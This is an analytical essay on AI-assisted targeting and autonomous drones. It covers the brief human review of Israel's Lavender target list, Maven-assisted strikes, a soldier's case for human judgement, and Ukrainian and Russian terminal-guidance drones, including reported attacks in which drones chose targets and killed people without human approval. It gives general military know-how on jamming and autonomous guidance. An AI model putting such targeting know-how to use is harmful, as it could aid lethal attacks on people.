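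One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. According to the testimony, the check often consisted of confirming that the person was a man. The officers also said the army approved wide use of the list after a check of several hundred names found it about 90 per cent accurate.

Such a check seems able to achieve little. Checking sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. If one name in ten is wrong, six of the sixty are mistakes, and confirming that the target is a man catches only the cases where the program or the intelligence had picked out a woman. A civilian man with a militant's old telephone would pass. If the list contained 37,000 names and the error rate applied to all of them, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

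The Israeli army rejected this description. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said that its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the army described its rules, while the officers described what they did in practice. The rules could require an independent examination, and an officer could still spend only 20 seconds on it. But the accounts also conflict about what the program did, and outsiders cannot resolve that from interviews and a press statement.

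An inquiry with access to the system's logs could settle much of the uncertainty about how officers reviewed targets. The logs might record how long officers kept each file open, which evidence they looked at, how many names they rejected, and whether they approved targets faster late in a shift. Investigators could then compare a sample of approvals with what the army later learned about the people it attacked.

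The Vincennes case shows the risk of relying on memory alone. Several crew members sincerely but wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending, and without the recordings their agreement would have looked like strong evidence. Guilt, anger or loyalty can also distort memories of the Gaza war, and journalists choose which witnesses to quote. But a log showing that an officer spent 20 seconds on a file cannot establish whether he had studied the case for an hour the day before, or whether his superior had told him to hurry. Witnesses can explain this, and they may be the only source when an army keeps its logs secret.

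No official inquiry appears to have published a finding on the role of AI-assisted targeting in a mistaken strike during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. American forces struck 1,000 or more targets with Maven's help on the first day, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate does not prove that anyone checked carelessly, since 50 officers working 12 hours each could have spent 36 minutes on every target, and planners may have chosen many targets months earlier. Determining whether officers prepared the strikes carefully or approved them automatically would require records of who checked what.

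### Ramos's case for human judgement

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, argues against removing people from the system, and he begins with a mistake he made himself. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a battle in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan when radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was approaching. His snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they attacked the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

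Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that a machine might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the final decision. His argument concerns close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that a soldier infers intent from behaviour and context, while software compares pixels with patterns from its training data. In his words, "AI computes; it does not judge." He does not think more data will give software the ability to judge.

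The Gettysburg, Patriot and Vincennes crews all misidentified aircraft, even with expensive radars and no rubble or crowds in the way. These cases weaken part of Ramos's argument. He thinks autonomous weapons may work high in the air or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter and targets are easier to distinguish. But an empty-looking sky can still contain thousands of friendly flights and a handful of missiles, and a jet with a silent transponder may look much like a threat.

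One could reply to Ramos that people made all these errors, including his own. A machine would not have been exhausted after twenty hours of fighting or afraid for its life. In the Vincennes case, a few lines of software could have determined more reliably than the crew whether the airliner was climbing.

But this reply compares a person's actual failure with a machine's hypothetical success. In the Afghan ridge case, a machine would have received the same intercepts and reports of movement. If it had combined three sources that shared one mistake, it might have reached the same conclusion with a high confidence score. In two of the air-defence cases, the software made the wrong classification first, and the people failed to correct it.

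The two positions conflict less than they seem to when the decision has several parts. A machine should measure whether an aircraft is climbing. Ramos has the better argument about whether a crouching child is a threat, because that judgment depends on meaning and intent. A sensible system would let software object to a person's factual errors, with a message such as "this track is climbing", and let the person refuse an attack that the software recommends. Either objection would stop the attack until someone resolved it, which would mean losing some real targets and sometimes being hit while waiting.

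Ramos also immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. A program cannot accept blame, and a force may lose something important if nobody can. However, human control does not guarantee public accountability. The Navy withheld the names of those responsible for the Gettysburg shootdown and any punishments, and a senior officer told reporters that he felt no obligation to publish them.

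### The mistakes nobody investigates

These cases are a biased sample because armed forces investigate attacks that went wrong. If an officer notices that a track is a friendly jet and cancels the shot, there is usually no inquiry. A rare exception is the third jet that the Gettysburg targeted. The ship held fire, and the public knows this only because the ship had already attacked two other jets.

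Accident reports can explain how human supervision fails, but nobody can calculate from them how often it succeeds. Suppose one crew's software wrongly nominates 100 friendly aircraft as targets in a year, and the crew catches 99 of the mistakes. Another crew's software makes one wrong nomination, and the crew approves it. Each crew has shot down one friendly aircraft, so each will be the subject of one inquiry. Both reports may describe an officer who trusted the screen too much, even though the first crew caught 99 per cent of its software's mistakes and the second caught none.

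The record is also biased towards mistakes that had witnesses. A navy knows when it has lost a jet, and pilots who eject can describe what happened. When a drone hits a farmer's lorry behind enemy lines, the army that launched it may record a destroyed military vehicle. Mistaken decisions not to fire are even harder to find. The Stark's failure to defend itself led to an inquiry because 37 sailors had died, but nobody investigates when a drone commander spares a real gun because he mistakes it for a lorry.

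Armies could correct part of this bias by reviewing ordinary days. A separate team would choose recorded hours at random, go through every nomination, and use later evidence to decide which ones the supervisors should have approved. Some cases would remain uncertain. Crews might also check more carefully if they expected a review, which would improve supervision but make the sample less typical.

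Estimating how often supervisors catch wrong nominations would take considerable work. If a detector makes one mistake in 200 nominations, reviewers would have to examine about 20,000 nominations to find 100 wrong ones. If the supervisors had caught 95 of those, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between 89 and 98 per cent.

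## Combat records from Ukraine and Russia

Drone crews on both sides of the war in Ukraine make enough attacks to provide samples this large, but neither army appears to have published a review of them. The public evidence consists of interviews, one soldier's statistics, sales material, videos and wreckage. It strongly suggests that automatic guidance helps drones reach their targets under jamming, but it includes very little about how often drones reach the wrong targets.

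### Why the end of the flight became automatic

A drone is most likely to lose its radio link just before impact. In 2025 CSIS described portable Russian jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable object. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 10 to 15 seconds to cross that distance. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends.

Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he describes how pilots coped without automatic guidance. A pilot who expected to lose the link near the ground would make the drone climb, point it at the target and hope inertia would carry it there. This often failed against anything as small as a doorway.

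Terminal guidance keeps steering a drone toward its target after the link to the pilot fails. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics that lets the pilot take back control after locking on, as long as the link still works. Early modules could steer a drone to its target from 400 metres away. By summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres, far outside the area jammed around a tank.

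The same article describes an attack on a warehouse that a Russian drone team was thought to be using. Jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones. A pilot and his navigator then sent a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. They agreed on the building and locked on. The drone lost its link on the way down, continued by itself and exploded against an outside wall. Another drone filmed the impact, but the crew could not tell whether the explosion had harmed anyone.

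Radio delay is another reason to automate the approach. According to CSIS, the pilot's signal can lag by two to three seconds. A lorry driving at 60 kilometres per hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot steers towards a place it has already left.

Terminal guidance is less useful when jamming starts earlier in the flight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in 2024 that Russia had placed jammers along the front line instead of near the targets. Drones then had trouble keeping their link from the moment of launch, and a pilot must see a target to lock onto it. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, can partly overcome this by holding the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area, so the pilot can search for a target on the far side.

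### The rise from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent

CSIS's 2025 study, the best-known source of figures on terminal guidance, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful engagements from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The figures come from interviews, and several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with them. These people knew the weapons well, but the companies sell the weapons, and people in a small industry may repeat figures they heard from one another.

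CSIS adds that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. This is roughly what the success rates imply, so it adds little independent evidence. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, a crew needs 1/*p* drones on average for one hit, which is 8.3 drones at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

The size of the improvement depends on how skilled the pilot already was. CSIS's interviewees said most missions with cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10 to 15 per cent, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. A rise to 75 per cent would multiply an ordinary pilot's success rate by at least five, but the best pilots' rate by only one and a half.

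Pilot skill may also explain part of the difference. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reports that Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, of which only 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, though the number may be much higher. Commanders may well have given this scarce equipment to their better crews. For example, if ordinary crews hit 15 per cent of their targets by hand, and better crews hit 40 per cent by hand and 75 per cent with the module, then the module accounts for only 35 points of the 60-point difference.

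It is also unclear what counts as success. Operators told CSIS that the software gets a drone within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily a weak spot. A damaged tank that drives away could therefore count as a success. The software also works better against tanks and artillery than against smaller targets, so a unit that mostly attacks large vehicles would report a higher success rate than one that attacks doorways.

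### One team's hundred flights

Jajcay kept statistics for his own team, whose drones had no automatic guidance. He does not give the number of flights, but his percentages show that the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined.

| Result | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Hit the target, but the warhead did not explode | About 10% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
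| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | About 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3% |
| Everything else, if the categories do not overlap | About 10% |

The first row counts only drones that correctly identified their target, so any attack on the wrong object would be in the last row, along with dead batteries and collisions with trees. These figures don't show whether any such attacks occurred.

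Terminal guidance could have saved some of the 31 per cent of drones lost to enemy jamming. If all of those drones had escaped jamming and then done as well as the others, the success rate would have risen from 43 per cent to 43/69, or about 62 per cent. The share that reached their targets, including those that failed to explode, would have risen from 53 to 77 per cent. The CSIS figure of 70–80 per cent is therefore believable as the share of drones that reach their targets, but less so as the share that also explode, because guidance software does not prevent warhead failures.

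The 43 per cent success rate also excludes missions that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference. Jajcay puts the rate at 20 to 30 per cent when these are included, so headquarters must have requested about 143 to 215 missions for every 100 flights.

Declined missions make it hard to compare drones with and without automatic guidance. Suppose headquarters asks for 100 missions. Without guidance, a crew accepts 50 and succeeds in 20, or 40 per cent. With guidance, it accepts 90, including many under heavy jamming, and succeeds in 32, or 36 per cent. The success rate per flight falls even though the crew hits 12 more targets. An army should therefore record every request as well as every launch.

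Jajcay also noticed that most of his team's targets had already been hit by another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb from a reusable drone. Fewer than one mission in ten delivered a precise strike that no other weapon could have made. Test flights could not have revealed this, because it resulted from how commanders chose to use the drones. Nor could they have revealed the losses to Ukrainian jamming, which happened because nobody had warned the team.

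### Later claims

More recent figures are no easier to check. DroneXL (2026) reports that the Bumblebee drone had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and that a sales pamphlet claims a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent. If the rate covered all 1,000 flights, its sampling error would be only about three percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the manufacturer counted every launch and how it defined a direct hit.

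Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones for a success rate "above 80%" for the Hornet, a longer-range drone linked to the same venture. A Russian source has little reason to promote a Ukrainian weapon, but Russian observers are more likely to see the drones that arrive than those that crash on the way, which could inflate the rate.

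Technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. This need not contradict CSIS, because a skilled pilot may do better than the software with a clear picture but much worse when jamming disrupts it. Suppose a pilot hits 80 per cent of targets without jamming and 10 per cent with it, while the software hits 65 per cent in both cases. The software does better overall once jamming affects more than about a fifth of flights.

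### Two sceptical judgements

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. It quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and still called it "raw". He said the guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. The quadcopters also had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

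That last claim conflicts with CSIS's report of recognition at one kilometre in combat. Cameras may explain the difference, since many FPV drones still use cheap analogue video with poor resolution. But the institute also quotes a company commander who said that Ukrainian forces were concentrating on fibre-optic drones. Their decision to use cables rather than wait for better software suggests that the software was not yet good enough for most soldiers.

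The institute's judgement about scale is now out of date. By the end of 2025 NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance spread widely among short-range quadcopters in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, which began attacking Russian supply convoys that spring. Widespread use shows that armies find the guidance worth buying, but manufacturers may still not have solved the problems with moving targets.

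CSIS judged in 2026 that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself. To meet that standard, a drone would have to receive only a goal, then plan its route, navigate without satellites, find and identify the target and choose how to attack it. A drone that falls short of this can still select and attack a target by itself, which is all that the American definition of an autonomous weapon requires. CSIS's judgement therefore does not mean that a human selected the target in every attack so far.

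### The crew behind each drone

Terminal guidance can save a great deal of labour without reducing the size of the crew. The usual three to six people still have to launch a self-guiding drone and find its target. But a crew of five needs about 42 person-missions for each hit at a success rate of 12 per cent, and only about 7 at 75 per cent.

An army short of soldiers will also want smaller crews, but some crew members check the target. In the warehouse attack, the navigator compared the drone's picture with a digital map before the pilot locked on. Jajcay's navigators usually also had video from other reconnaissance drones, so they could notice mistakes that the pilot's camera did not reveal. If one person replaced the whole crew, a human would still approve each attack, but with fewer independent checks.

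Training is getting shorter too. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas Jajcay says the basic course for Ukrainian pilots takes about five weeks. A day may be enough to learn to lock onto a vehicle, but probably not to learn to tell a military lorry under a tarpaulin from a farmer's lorry.

### Russia's V2U

CSIS considers the V2U the Russian drone closest to full autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War probably describes the same drone, though it doesn't name it. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist reported six V2Us flying together, with wings of different colours to help them recognise one another. Each reportedly had a three-kilogram warhead, a range of up to 80 kilometres, a camera, a laser rangefinder and a Jetson, a small computer from the American company Nvidia. The drone navigates by comparing the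 ground with stored images, then detects, classifies and selects a target. It can reportedly attack without an operator's authorisation.

Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six. That is 900 to 1,500 a month, enough to measure even fairly rare mistakes, but no count of what they hit appears to be public. Accounts conflict on whether an operator still chooses the targets, and the parts found in a wreck don't show which is right, because a Jetson computer can be used either to search for targets autonomously or to follow one that a person chose.

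### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The earliest reported deaths in this war from drones that chose their own targets occurred in a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, described the test to New Scientist in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, a crew sent ten quadcopters to the front in a mode that let them search for targets and attack without approval. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones had no radio connection and sent back no video.

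Crews later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This is weak evidence that they caused the deaths, because artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers near Chasiv Yar, and a body found afterwards does not show which weapon killed the person. Pictures taken just before the attack, or fragments matched to one of the ten drones, would have made the claim much stronger.

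Even if the claim is right, it leaves most of the ten drones unaccounted for. If one drone hit each of the three targets, the other seven may have crashed, missed or hit something that the later flights did not find. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. It may have, but a single test with ten drones is weak evidence of how later versions would perform.

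The account also has only one source, a man who sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Ukraine has not officially confirmed the test. But the man was admitting to something that many people would condemn, which makes it less likely that he invented it.

### The Zaporizhzhia gas station

A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 provides better physical evidence. A Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. Once close, the drone chose its own exact aim point, most likely the propane tanks. According to The Insider, it failed to get round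 a building beside the station.

A Ukrainian forensic team, military officials and drone experts examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* sets out their reasons for calling the drones autonomous:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
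- The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain, and its code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio at the end of its flight. They do not prove that it chose a target, because a drone could also follow stored terrain images to a fixed point. The code would show which explanation is correct, but the public has only Ukrainian officials' description of it. Reporters saw the remains of two similar drones and photographed their computers, and Nvidia confirmed the computer model. The newspaper's report does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

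The officials' account is still plausible. They had found similar wreckage before 6 July and said that Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She also wrote the 2025 study with the 70–80 per cent figure and co-wrote the 2026 paper, so much of the public analysis of these weapons depends on one researcher's judgement.

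It is unclear whether the deaths were an unintended engagement. The drone presumably failed, since it hit the wall instead of its aim point. But people had chosen to send it to a gas station, and local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. If the drone had worked perfectly and blown up the propane tanks, it might have killed more people. Requiring an operator to approve the final aim point would not have protected the victims if the operator wanted to hit the tanks.

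### Ukraine's rule on human approval

Ukraine's stated policy is that people decide whether to attack. CSIS found in 2025 that engagement decisions remained "squarely in the human domain" and that operators could override the autonomous functions. Published descriptions of the rule differ. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) states that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, this would ban the terminal guidance that Ukrainian crews use every day. *Line Crossed?* describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting in that stage, which fits better with what crews do, since they may let software finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen.

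Practice may already go further than the policy. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. According to Meduza, no deaths from those tests have been reported. Tom's Hardware reports that officials have also talked to manufacturers about relaxing the rule. If the 2024 test took place as described, at least one group of drones has already attacked people without human approval.

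The equipment does little to enforce the rule. CSIS describes an add-on module from the Ukrainian company ZIR that recognises infantry, civilian cars and armoured vehicles, among other things. An operator normally confirms the target, but the company's system can also be assigned to find and destroy targets inside a set zone without any communication.

Human approval also leaves a record, because the ground station can save the picture, the time and the pilot's name when a pilot locks onto a vehicle. A drone with no link to the station leaves no such record. Small Wars Journal warns that the missing record would make unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny.

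### Hits on the wrong target

None of the published hit rates measures how often drones struck something the commander did not mean to attack. Terminal guidance could reduce such mistakes. A pilot who loses the video feed at 200 metres can no longer control where the drone lands, and it may hit a house. Software that keeps the drone aimed at the original target avoids this.

The software can also introduce errors. According to the Institute for the Study of War, video from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The same error could have sent the drone into a civilian car.

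The total number of wrong hits also depends on how many drones now arrive. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones and 2 per cent of hits are on the wrong object. A hit rate of 15 per cent would produce 3 wrong hits, while a rate of 75 per cent would produce 15, even though the drones are no less accurate in choosing between objects. To keep the number at 3, the army would have to cut the share of wrong hits to 0.4 per cent or launch only a fifth as many drones.

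A higher hit rate is much easier to prove than a lower rate of mistakes. An army could assign scarce guidance modules to crews by lottery, which would remove the difference in pilot skill. About a dozen flights in each group would probably be enough to distinguish a hit rate of 15 per cent from one of 75 per cent. The army would need about 4,700 attacks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a wrong-target rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent.

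No test range is likely to stage that many attacks against a real enemy, but armies in this war could record that many within months. They would have to know what each drone hit. If crews could establish this for only one attack in five, each group would need more than 23,000 attacks. Even then, the checked attacks might not be typical, because jamming tends to cut the video on the same flights where the software has to finish the attack alone.
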